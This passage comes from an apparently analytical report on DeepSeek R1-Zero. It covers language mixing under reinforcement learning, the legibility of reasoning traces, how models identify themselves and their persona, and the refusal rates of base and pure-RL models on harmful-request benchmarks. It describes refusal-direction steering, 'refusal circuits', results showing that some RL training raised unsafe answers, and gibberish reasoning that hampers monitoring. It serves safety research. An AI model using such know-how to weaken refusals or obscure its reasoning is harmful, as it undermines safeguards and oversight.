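| Correct, clear English | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +1.3 | +1 |
| Correct, English and Chinese mixed | 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 | +0.6 | +1 |
| Wrong, courteous | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1 |
| Wrong, courteous | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1 |

Training now favours the clear answer over the mixed one, and still favours both over a wrong one. The language reward has the most effect on easy questions. If all four answers are correct and one is only 90% English, only the language reward differs, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small gap. The mixed answer gets an advantage of −1.7 and the others get +0.6. Without the language reward, all four advantages would be zero.

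This reward covers only one part of readability. A fluent but meaningless English response scores 1.0, and a clear Chinese solution scores slightly lower for each English technical term it uses.

DeepSeek tested the language reward by running reinforcement learning with and without it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small Qwen model that it had fine-tuned on reasoning examples. Language consistency declined gradually during training without the reward but held steady with it. Performance with the reward was comparable in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek kept the reward in R1's training because people prefer text they can read.

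A lack of example conversations cannot be the whole cause of language mixing. R1-Zero had no such examples and mixed languages, but the small Qwen model did have them, and its language still drifted in the run without the reward. The supplement is inconsistent about which examples these were. In one passage they are the cold-start data, but according to another, all the distilled models were trained on the later set of about 800,000. DeepSeek had screened both sets for mixed languages, so a model can evidently start from text in one language and still begin mixing languages during reinforcement learning.

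### Counting switches in R1-Zero

Li and colleagues are among the few who have measured language mixing in R1-Zero itself. They gave ten models the 500 problems of MATH500 in English and in Chinese, ignored formulas, and counted how many times the text switched between the two languages. The table gives the results for eight of the models on the Chinese prompts.

| Model | Training | Responses with a switch | Switches per problem | Share of text in the other language |
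|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining only | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Assistant training | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | Pure RL | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | SFT and RL | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Assistant training | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RL for reasoning | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
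| QwQ-32B | RL for reasoning | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |

On English prompts, neither R1-Zero nor R1 switched languages. On Chinese prompts, R1-Zero switched in far fewer responses than R1, which DeepSeek had trained to stop mixing languages. Li and colleagues point out that this contradicts DeepSeek's account. However, R1-Zero wrote about twice as large a share of its text in the other language. This would fit R1-Zero writing a few long passages or whole answers in English, whereas R1 seems to have inserted a word or two at a time.

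The test probably understates R1-Zero's mixing in ordinary use. Li and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy arises because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. DeepSeek sampled more randomly in both training and evaluation, and warns that greedy decoding makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves and gives unstable results. MATH500 is also easy for R1-Zero, which solves 95.9% of it, and mixing tends to increase on harder problems.

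In Li and colleagues' table, 32.2% of V3-Base's responses mix languages, compared with 10.9% of R1-Zero's. They set aside the V3-Base figure because that model keeps producing irrelevant text after answering, which gives it more opportunities to switch languages. The table therefore doesn't show whether pure reinforcement learning made R1-Zero mix languages more than its base model did. V3, which had the same base model and full assistant training, rarely mixes languages.

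### Three explanations for the mixing

DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's language mixing to pretraining data that was mostly Chinese and English. A second explanation is that the reward did not depend on language, so the model had no incentive to stay in the language of the question. A third is that switching languages helps the model find correct answers, in which case reinforcement learning would encourage it.

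The mix of languages in a model's pretraining data is a good predictor of which languages appear in its reasoning, while geography and relatedness between languages do not explain the pattern. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models questions in up to 15 languages. The models mostly kept to English or Chinese when the question was in one of those, but mixed English, Chinese or both into their reasoning about questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese. The researchers also used the logit lens, a method that converts a network's intermediate states into the tokens they would predict, and found that the scripts inside the models closely matched those in the written reasoning. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, likewise found that English dominated mixed reasoning for most prompt languages, with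 Chinese often dominant for Arabic, Hindi and Thai.

In DeepSeek's run without the language reward, language consistency declined steadily, which suggests that answers in the other language, or in a mixture, were more often correct. If language had no connection to correctness, consistency should have drifted at random, as the first section explained. Pretraining alone cannot explain the decline either, because the pretraining data does not change during reinforcement learning.

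Li and colleagues examined saved checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, an open reasoning model, and found that language mixing increased as reinforcement learning went on. Within the groups of answers that GRPO compares, those that switched language scored better than those that did not, so GRPO made switching more probable.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a more drastic change in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, which was trained with GRPO on primary-school mathematics problems translated into Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in the model's test responses fell from about 83% before training to 0.3% afterwards, when nearly all the rest were English. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. Most of the switch happened within about 150 training steps. Early in training, the model occasionally answered in English. Those answers were correct more often, and each correct one made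 English more likely.

The same experiments suggest that pretraining plays a role. OLMo 2, which was pretrained mainly in English, stopped using all five languages it was later trained in, while the more multilingual Llama and Qwen models kept using Chinese and Japanese. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. A small Qwen model trained on easy Korean problems still wrote 94% of its words in Korean, but the share fell to 14.5% when the training included harder problems.

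All the models in these experiments began as instruction-tuned assistants. They had learned from examples to reply in the user's language, but several stopped doing so when they were rewarded only for correctness. A language consistency reward almost completely prevented the collapse in the Ukrainian run, but modestly reduced accuracy. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also reports that enforcing consistency during reinforcement learning, by prompt or by reward, made models significantly worse at problems in languages other than the one used for training.

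### Whether mixing itself helps

These results show that using a stronger language helps, which is different from showing that mixing two languages helps. The Ukrainian run is the clearest example, because the trained model wrote almost entirely in English.

Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by blocking all tokens of one language in QwQ-32B-Preview's output. Restricting the model to Chinese on Chinese prompts lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points but raised it on fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. They attribute the increase to the model being better at such problems in Chinese, the language in which most of them would have appeared in its pretraining data. The model may do better on both sets when it can use its strongest language for the material.

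Wang and colleagues got a similar result with a wider range of languages. They took three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output and restricted which scripts the models could use while reasoning about logic puzzles. On Hindi questions, restricting the models to Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, and the native script gave the worst results. But allowing both Latin and Chinese scripts was no better than allowing only one of them. Wang and colleagues also cite a contrary finding by Xie and colleagues (2025) that responses without language mixing were more accurate on logic problems.

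The best evidence that language mixing itself can help comes from another experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained a small classifier to predict whether switching languages at a given point would help or harm, and used it to guide the model as it wrote. Accuracy rose by 2.92 points, which suggests that the model did not choose its switches well on its own.

Lin and Jurgens analysed a much larger sample of more than 80,000 reasoning traces from models they had fine-tuned to change how they switch languages. Correct answers were associated with reasoning mainly in English, switches that preserved the meaning and a more even balance of languages. Dense switching back and forth was associated with wrong answers. In their earlier sample of 7,000 traces from 15 models, the density of switching was not significantly associated with correctness. These findings don't establish causation, and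 a model may switch more because it is failing to solve the problem, as in the fourth pattern Li and colleagues describe.

For R1-Zero, the most likely account combines all three explanations. Pretraining made the model fluent in two languages and better in one or the other depending on the material. The reward did not depend on which language the model used, so even a slight advantage in accuracy could gradually change its choice of language. The advantage was probably small, since V3-Base is strong in both languages and the language reward reduced performance only slightly in DeepSeek's own test. None of the experiments repeats R1-Zero's training from V3-Base with the language reward added, which would test this account directly.

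### Illegible reasoning

A chain of thought can stay in one language and still make no sense. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a fragment of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025: "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". OpenAI released o3 as an assistant, so training for that role does not guarantee readable thinking. One fragment does not show how common such text is.

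*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), by a researcher who posts as Jozdien, tried to measure how legible chains of thought are. He sampled three responses from R1 to each of 100 GPQA Diamond questions, with the answer options removed. GPT-4o graded each chain of thought, giving higher scores to less legible text. The paper reports an average score of 4.30 for R1, with 29.4% of responses scoring 7 or above, a range that included gibberish.

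The result for R1 did not replicate when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran Jozdien's code (*r1 cot illegibility revisited*). Both tests used copies of R1 hosted by outside companies, and the main difference between them was the host.

| | Original run (Targon) | Repeat (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
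| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Nostalgebraist calculated the 20.3% figure from Jozdien's data, and it does not match the paper's percentage. In the repeat, no response scored above 5. R1 also answered more accurately, especially on questions where the first host's copy had written gibberish. A copy of the model that worked better would produce both differences, so much of the gibberish probably came from the first host's set-up rather than R1's training. In a reply, Jozdien called the argument "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper did not substantiate some of its claims. He added that the grader had also marked down some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

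These scores are for R1, which was trained with cold-start data and a language reward, so they do not measure how legible R1-Zero is. They are still a reason for anyone testing R1-Zero through an outside host to check first that the copy performs as well as DeepSeek's own.

There is better reason to think that reinforcement learning can produce nonsense under some conditions. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from autumn 2025, took models fine-tuned on R1's output and trained them further on mathematics. It varied settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. In several set-ups, especially those with high temperatures, the models reached high accuracy while their reasoning contained nonsensical tokens. The reward allows such tokens to persist because a stray token that doesn't spoil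 the answer shares in the answer's positive advantage. DeepSeek had a related problem in the last stage of R1's training, where it lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text. It had trained R1-Zero at 1 throughout.

### Whether the final answer stays readable

For most users, the reply matters more than the chain of thought that precedes it. Wang and colleagues examined the two separately in a range of models, not including R1-Zero, and found that final answers mostly stayed in the user's language even when the reasoning did not. They also compared ten models on nine science, mathematics and computing subjects. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking mixed languages the most in all nine, so language mixing is not limited to models from Chinese developers.

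Wang and colleagues think the answers stay in the right language because developers apply examples and rewards to the final answer and leave the reasoning unconstrained. That explanation does not apply to R1-Zero, whose reward depended on whether the answer was correct, not on the language of the text around it. When training rewards only correctness, the answer can change language as well. The word counts for the Ukrainian-trained Llama model cover its whole response, so a Ukrainian user would have received an explanation almost entirely in English. DeepSeek warns that even R1 may both reason and reply in English when the question is in neither of its main languages, English and Chinese.

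R1-Zero largely avoids the problem on mathematics because a bare number is readable in any language. There is little evidence about requests that call for prose. Li and colleagues used only mathematics problems, and their figures do not separate the reply from the reasoning. R1-Zero's low AlpacaEval score shows that judges seldom preferred its replies, but not whether they found them hard to read, in the wrong language or too short.

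## Reports of identity, voice and conversation

Developers usually train a chat assistant to use a particular name and voice, and to stop and wait for the user's next message. R1-Zero had no such training. DeepSeek's main observation about its voice concerns pronouns.

### "We" and "I"

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person while solving problems, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek found that users prefer reasoning that reads like one person's thoughts, so it put R1's cold-start data in the first person. The company warns that this style may "elicit unwarranted trust" and that it reflects DeepSeek's engineering, not human-like intelligence.

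DeepSeek doesn't report how often R1-Zero writes "we", and the model sometimes writes "I" instead. In the "aha moment" excerpt, a partly trained R1-Zero writes both "We started with the equation" and "I could square both sides again". Textbooks and worked solutions normally use "we", so R1-Zero may have picked up the habit from the mathematics in its pretraining data. The habit is therefore weak evidence about identity, since a model can write "we" throughout a proof and still answer "I am ChatGPT" when asked who it is.

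### Examples about identity and greetings

R1 learned to describe itself from examples. Its second round of SFT included about 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning, some of them from the "self-cognition" data that DeepSeek had already used for V3. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer, but DeepSeek left it out for simple messages such as "hello". R1 could learn from these examples that a greeting needs only a short reply.

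R1-Zero had only its template to describe the Assistant, and the template does not give the Assistant a name or developer or identify it as a machine. R1-Zero probably writes out some thinking even before answering "hello", because the format reward applied to every training question.

Some developers now train identity much more heavily. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company Reflection taught its assistant, Beam, to keep one identity. Reflection first fine-tuned the model on handwritten and synthetic examples. Half used Reflection's own system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and half used a generic one. Reflection then ran reinforcement learning on questions about identity, including attempts to persuade the model to abandon its own, and a judge scored the replies.

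### First-hand accounts of R1-Zero

Few people have been able to talk to R1-Zero. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) acknowledges two companies for hosting the model and notes that hardly any others did. The model is also far too large to run on an ordinary computer.

The available accounts are anecdotes. In *readability and language mixing issues*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called unakar asked for evidence of R1-Zero's reported faults, saying they had "tested many samples and found its output to be quite normal". One other user replied that they did see mixed languages. Neither posted a sample or named the prompt template. Another post, dubrado's *Deep Seek R1 on Hyperbolic*, repeats a claim from Hyperbolic, which was selling access to the model, that R1-Zero is "the least censored LLM I've ever used" and answers sensitive questions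 about China directly. The post includes no transcript or template.

None of these people mentions what R1-Zero calls itself, how it handles small talk, how much its answers vary between samples or whether it invents the user's next turn. Inventing a turn is a real possibility because the template labels the two speakers, so another line from the User is a likely continuation once the Assistant has answered. A base model may write that line and then answer it.

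Reinforcement learning discourages a model from inventing a second turn after its answer only if doing so affects the score. The invented turn makes no difference if the checking program reads the first answer in a response, but it can make a correct response count as wrong if the program reads the last one. There is very slight evidence that R1-Zero learned to stop. Li and colleagues discounted V3-Base's language-switching figure because of the text it added after its answers, but they did not discount R1-Zero's. Their prompts were all mathematics problems, so R1-Zero may behave differently in casual conversation.

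R1-Zero was also never trained on follow-up messages from a user, because each of its training prompts contained a single question. R1 had little such training, since most of its SFT examples contain only one exchange. DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit R1 in longer conversations.

### Giving another company's name

There is more evidence on how models with assistant training identify themselves, and some of it bears on R1-Zero. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a post from March 2026, covers 102 models that Claude questioned without a system prompt. The 32 prompts included "What is your name?", "hi" and Chinese equivalents, and each model gave 56 responses. The post gives both 36 and 38 as the number of models that identified themselves as a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%. DeepSeek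 V3's rate was 16%, and the post reports that it identified itself as ChatGPT.

The V3 result is the most relevant because V3 and R1-Zero share a base model. V3 was trained on examples of how to describe itself and still gave a wrong name about one time in six. R1-Zero had no such examples to counteract whatever V3-Base had picked up from the OpenAI answers in its pretraining data. R1-Zero therefore probably doesn't call itself DeepSeek reliably, and ChatGPT is the most likely wrong name. This is an inference from V3, which the author tested through an intermediary that may have altered its behaviour.

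A reader's comment on *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a case closer to R1-Zero's. The commenter says that some models pretrained on text from before 2022, then fine-tuned on examples that never named them, call themselves Siri or Alexa. The commenter gives no data, but the claim is plausible because Siri and Alexa were the best-known AI assistants in text from that period.

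A model can also give different names for itself from one sample to the next. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Kimi K3, given an empty system prompt, identified itself as Kimi in six of ten samples and as Claude in the other four, so the true rate for Claude could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The post also cites a study by Greenblatt in which most of the wrong names came from a single phrasing of the question. *Who do LLMs self identify as* sampled each prompt five times and found that about 8% of answers to short questions, pooled across all its models, gave a wrong name, usually ChatGPT or Claude. A single transcript in which R1-Zero named itself would therefore be weak evidence of a settled identity.

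### One character among many

Pretraining text contains the words of many writers and fictional characters, and a model that predicts it well must be able to continue it in any of their voices. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that later training brings out one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* compares a chat to a story in which the model writes the Assistant's lines. A base model can already do this in a rudimentary way, but its performance is "pure roleplay".

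If this account is right, R1-Zero's template gave the model a character to play, and reinforcement learning then favoured whichever way of playing it solved the most problems. This would encourage patience and careful checking. The character's name, manners and life story would probably stay close to what the base model supplied, because they would not help solve problems.

Evidence from models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) supports the first half of the account, that the characters exist before assistant training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as humour or malice. The vector for "evil" reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, very early in pretraining, but the one for humour had barely appeared by the end.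 Vectors taken from the base model still worked when the researchers added them to versions of Olmo 3 with assistant training. R1-Zero skipped two stages of Olmo 3's assistant training: SFT, which suppressed only the impolite persona, and the later training on pairs of better and worse responses, which reduced harm.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant itself. They had three models with assistant training play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering the same 240 questions, and averaged the activations for each role. They did the same while the models answered as themselves. The roles differed most along a line running from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as reviewers and consultants, and the models' ordinary selves sat close to the professional end. They then defined

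Assistant Axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the roles

Researchers can make a model more or less like the Assistant by adding a multiple of this axis to its activations as it writes, which is called steering. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience.

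To find out what the axis represents before assistant training, Lu and colleagues took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. Base models do not reliably take turns, so the researchers supplied openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and sampled 400 continuations of each at every steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants, and more who described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Fewer described a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the Assistant is mainly built on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that assistant training adds associations such as being an AI.

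This is good evidence that a helpful voice can come from pretraining alone, but it does not show that a base model adopts that voice by default, because Lu and colleagues steered the models towards it, using a direction they had found in trained assistants. If R1-Zero's Assistant draws on the same pretraining material, it might introduce itself as a human expert, as the steered Qwen did, but the survey result for V3 suggests it would call itself ChatGPT. The word "Assistant" in the template may make ChatGPT more likely, since the openings used with Gemma and Llama did not mention an assistant.

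### Whether the persona is erratic

A model whose developer never trained a persona would probably have an erratic one, since even trained assistants drift. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues' three models stayed close to the Assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed their emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. Lu and colleagues describe assistant training as tying a model only loosely to its persona. R1-Zero lacks even that tie, though it may well be steady on the technical questions that resemble its training.

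Lu and colleagues tested no model trained by pure RL, and neither the persona-vector study nor the surveys of names report results for one. The claim that such models have an erratic persona is so far only an inference.

The closest measurement is of how much a model's responses differ in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 7B that share one base model. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks, including stories, summaries and questions about contested values. They turned each response into a vector representing its meaning and averaged the distance between every pair. The six versions trained by pure RL kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Of the two fully trained versions, the one for reasoning kept 38% and the one for ordinary chat kept 34%.

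Pure RL seems to have left the models' story writing much as it was. Their stories were about as varied as the base model's, and a judge preferred them only about half the time. The fully trained models wrote far more uniform stories, but the judge preferred these to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

If R1-Zero is similar to Karouzos and colleagues' models, its persona should vary about as much as V3-Base's does under the same template. But those models may have changed less in training than R1-Zero did. They solved 49% to 61% of primary-school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for their base model, whereas R1-Zero improved greatly at mathematics. Varied text also doesn't imply a varied persona, since one character can tell 16 different stories.

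Some evidence also suggests that rewards for correct answers make a model's behaviour steadier. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) measured how much models' results change when a prompt assigns them a persona. Qwen3 models, whose training relied on such rewards, changed less than Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. According to the paper, a model that resists irrelevant personas may also be worse at playing one on request. The three families differ in much besides their rewards, and all had assistant training, so the comparison is only weak evidence about R1-Zero. A direct test would be to ask R1-Zero and V3-Base "Who are you?" a few hundred times each under the same template and compare the spread of answers.

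## Tests with harmful requests, before and after reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning included no harmful requests, so its response to one depends on what V3-Base would have done and on side effects of training on subjects such as mathematics and code. Judging those side effects requires knowing how often base models refuse before any reinforcement learning.

### How often base models refuse

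Base models can refuse harmful requests, although many researchers assumed that models learn to do so only in assistant training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set of such requests. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were not refusing at random.

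Each model needed its own prompt. Qwen's base model could use the chat version's template. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers adjusted the template and labelled the second speaker "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they used only the labels USER and ASSISTANT. They left out the chat version's usual opening sentence, about an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", because it would have shown the base model how to behave.

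A commenter on the post tested Pythia 12B, an older open model trained on a public collection of text. With plain speaker labels, it refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. With the sentence about a polite assistant, it refused all of them. Many of these refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which a model says it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out.

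This was an informal test of one model, but R1-Zero's template also begins by describing an Assistant, so R1-Zero's refusal rate could depend heavily on that preamble. Another commenter says a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were released after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may have included its refusals. LLaMA 1 was trained on data from before ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests, though its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of its chat version.

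Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, report a wider range. On harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset, Llama-3-8B refused 48.0%, Qwen2.5-7B 35.2% and Mistral-7B 15.6%. They counted both stock refusal phrases and plainer statements declining the request. The paper describes all three as base models, but its appendix labels the Mistral model as instruction-tuned. They say they chose that version for their training experiments because the base model did not reliably follow the instruction format. The 15.6% figure therefore probably does not come from a base model, and without it the range is 35% to 48%. The appendix also says that this test had 50 prompts. Scores of 35.2% and 15.6% are impossible with one response per prompt, so the figures are best read as approximate.

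### Refusals, harmful answers and everything else

Yu and colleagues also tested the three models on 159 prompts from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and measured refusals and harmful answers separately. A classifier checked the first 150 characters of each response for a refusal. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for flagging unsafe text, labeled each response as harmful or not.

| Model | Refused | Judged harmful | Sum |
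|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.35% | 48.43% | 103.78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.01% | 32.70% | 93.71% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 35.85% | 42.14% | 77.99% |

The Mistral row adds up to less than 100% because at least 22% of the model's responses neither refused nor gave harmful help. Those responses could have been harmless advice, text on another subject or repetition. The Llama row adds up to more than 100%, so at least six responses began with refusal wording but still contained something that Llama Guard flagged. Counting stock phrases can therefore count too many refusals as well as too few.

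Many safety tests measure only the share of responses that are harmful, and a low share can come from refusals or from a failure to answer. A model that writes gibberish would get a perfect score. Terminology can hide the difference. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives "refusal accuracy" for several benchmarks but defines it as the inverse of the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response. On WildJailbreak, the report averages that figure with the share of benign prompts that the model answers, so a model that wrote only gibberish would score 100 on the harmful prompts, 0 on the benign ones, and 50 overall.

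Results also vary widely between sets of prompts. According to Yu and colleagues, the Qwen2.5-7B base model gave harmful responses to 7.5% of the prompts in AdvBench, 34.0% in a second run on HarmBench and 61.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. XSTest's harmful prompts closely resemble its harmless ones, which may make them harder to recognize. The same model refused 5.2% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, and Llama-3-8B refused 0.8%. Both models evidently distinguish harmful from harmless requests to some extent, but neither has a single refusal rate to use as a baseline for all purposes.

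### Recognizing harm without declining

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports in an appendix that base models already represent harmful and harmless requests differently in their activations. One would expect this from pretraining, because a model needs to recognize that a forum thread is about fraud to predict the next post, whether that post is a warning or a set of instructions. A model that recognizes a harmful request will decline it only if that recognition also makes a refusal the most likely continuation.

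Kissane and colleagues tested whether base models have this connection, using a method from Arditi and colleagues. They recorded a model's activations on 32 pairs of instructions and computed

refusal direction = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

They then added a multiple of this direction to the base model's activations as it processed a request. With this addition, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests, and they could be made to refuse harmless ones too. Directions from the base model and from its chat version both worked. This means the internal signal for harm in these base models can trigger a refusal, although it often fails to without the addition. The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. The direction taken from its own base activations often produced incompetent refusals, so it may have partly represented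 difficulty with the request.

To find the parts of the network that produce refusals, Yu and colleagues froze the model's weights and searched for a small set of neurons that would make the model refuse harmful prompts when the other neurons of the same type were switched off. With sets containing less than 1% of those neurons, the model refused every BeaverTails prompt in the test. They call such a set a "refusal circuit" and conclude that base models have a weak refusal mechanism before any safety training.

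A circuit that refused every request would also score 100%, so the score does not show that the circuit can tell when to refuse. The search selected neurons for producing refusals, and the paper does not report how the isolated circuits respond to harmless requests. Separate searches of the same model also found circuits that shared only 26% of their neurons, so many different sets of neurons can produce refusals. The experiment is good evidence that a base model can refuse, but the low refusal rates on XSTest's harmless prompts are better evidence that it refuses selectively.

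*AlphaAlign* (2025) reports that a small base model trained with a safety reward recognized harmful content early on. R1-Zero probably inherited a similar ability from V3-Base, but its training did not reward using that ability.

### No scores for R1-Zero

A limited search found no tests with harmful requests for R1-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero or the ten models that Zeng and colleagues trained. The nearest thing is Hyperbolic's claim, quoted earlier, that R1-Zero is the "least censored" model.

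*DeepSeek-R1* says that the "base models" of R1 and V3 have low rejection rates and higher unsafe rates. Here "base models" seems to mean the finished models without DeepSeek's separate risk control system, not V3-Base. Marjanović and colleagues gave 200 HarmBench requests to R1, but R1 had been through SFT and had a safety reward, so its results can't be used in place of results for R1-Zero.

Pure RL training might leave refusal as it was in the base model, because harmful requests never come up during training. Or it might weaken refusal, because declining a mathematics problem never earns the accuracy reward, and a habit of always attempting an answer could carry over to other requests. Finding out which happens requires testing the same model before and after training.

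### Olmo 3 before and after pure RL training

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) made the only direct comparison the search found, in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B, including the base model and five "RL-Zero" versions whose names indicate what each was trained on: mathematics, code, instruction following (IF), general requests, or a mix.

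They used two sets of harmful requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts in 44 categories, of which a loading error left 436. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, supplied 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. Each model gave one response to each prompt, using greedy decoding. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the final answer gave substantive help with the harmful request:

unsafe rate = answers judged unsafe / answers judged

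For SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues also ran the benchmark's own judge, a fine-tuned Mistral model that classifies whether a response fulfils the request. The last three rows of the table show versions with assistant training, for comparison.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| RL-Zero Math | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
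| RL-Zero Code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero IF | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero General | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| RL-Zero Mix | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

The base model gave no substantive harmful help on 61% of the SORRY-Bench prompts, but the table doesn't show how many of those responses were refusals. The other columns don't give refusal rates either.

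The Math version, which is the closest to R1-Zero, gave 17 fewer unsafe answers than the base model on SORRY-Bench but 45 more on AILuminate. A rough calculation suggests that chance could easily explain the first difference and might explain the second. These figures provide no evidence that training on mathematics removes whatever tendency to refuse a base model has, and little evidence that learning to reason makes a model more cautious about harmful requests without a reward for caution.

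This result may not carry over to R1-Zero, which improved far more at mathematics than the pure RL versions of Olmo 3 7B that Karouzos and colleagues tested. Heavier training could have greater side effects on refusal, making it more or less frequent.

The Code version's rate of unsafe answers was 13 points below the base model's on SORRY-Bench but less than 3 points below it on AILuminate. The IF and General versions changed much more. The IF version gave roughly a quarter as many unsafe answers as the base model on SORRY-Bench, while the General version gave more than the base model on both benchmarks. All five versions started from the same base model, so pure RL training has no single effect on these scores. The effect seems to depend heavily on what the training rewards and which prompts it uses.

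The General version may have become both more useful and more harmful because it learned to give full replies. A base model often fails to complete requests of any kind. Training on general requests should correct this, but without examples of what to decline, the model may also give full replies to harmful requests. The result is less relevant to R1-Zero because the General version was probably rewarded in a different way, since a program can rarely check the answer to an open-ended request.

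The comparison with the base model also mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt template, because Latif and colleagues gave the base model a raw completion template and the RL-Zero versions their own chat templates. The template's effect may be large, since in the Pythia test changing only the wording of the prompt moved the refusal rate from 13% to 100%. Running the base model under each RL-Zero template would separate the two effects. Comparisons among the RL-Zero versions are less affected if their templates are similar.

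### Disagreement among the judges

The choice of judge also affects whether pure RL training appears to make a model more harmful. In a supplementary analysis, Latif and colleagues compared how three language models judged three versions of Olmo 3 7B. This analysis used a different protocol from the main test, so its percentages are not comparable with those above.

| Version | Claude Haiku | GPT | Claude Opus |
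|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| RL-Zero Math | 46% | 41% | 20% |
| RL-Zero General | 67% | 31% | 21% |

Haiku rates the General version as much more harmful than the base model, GPT rates the two about equally, and Opus rates the General version as less harmful. Latif and colleagues say that the judges' ratings differ more in absolute level than in ordering, and they report rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between judges. That may hold across a wider set of models, but each judge puts these three versions in a different order.

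The judges disagreed partly because Haiku is strict. Of 246 responses on which they disagreed, Haiku alone rated 134 unsafe. Many of these were borderline explanations, long discussions of a harmful subject, or short, ambiguous answers. A model trained to write full replies may produce more text of this kind, and Haiku would then rate more of its responses unsafe even if they gave no more practical help. Latif and colleagues excluded the responses that Opus declined to score, including some about chemical and biological weapons.

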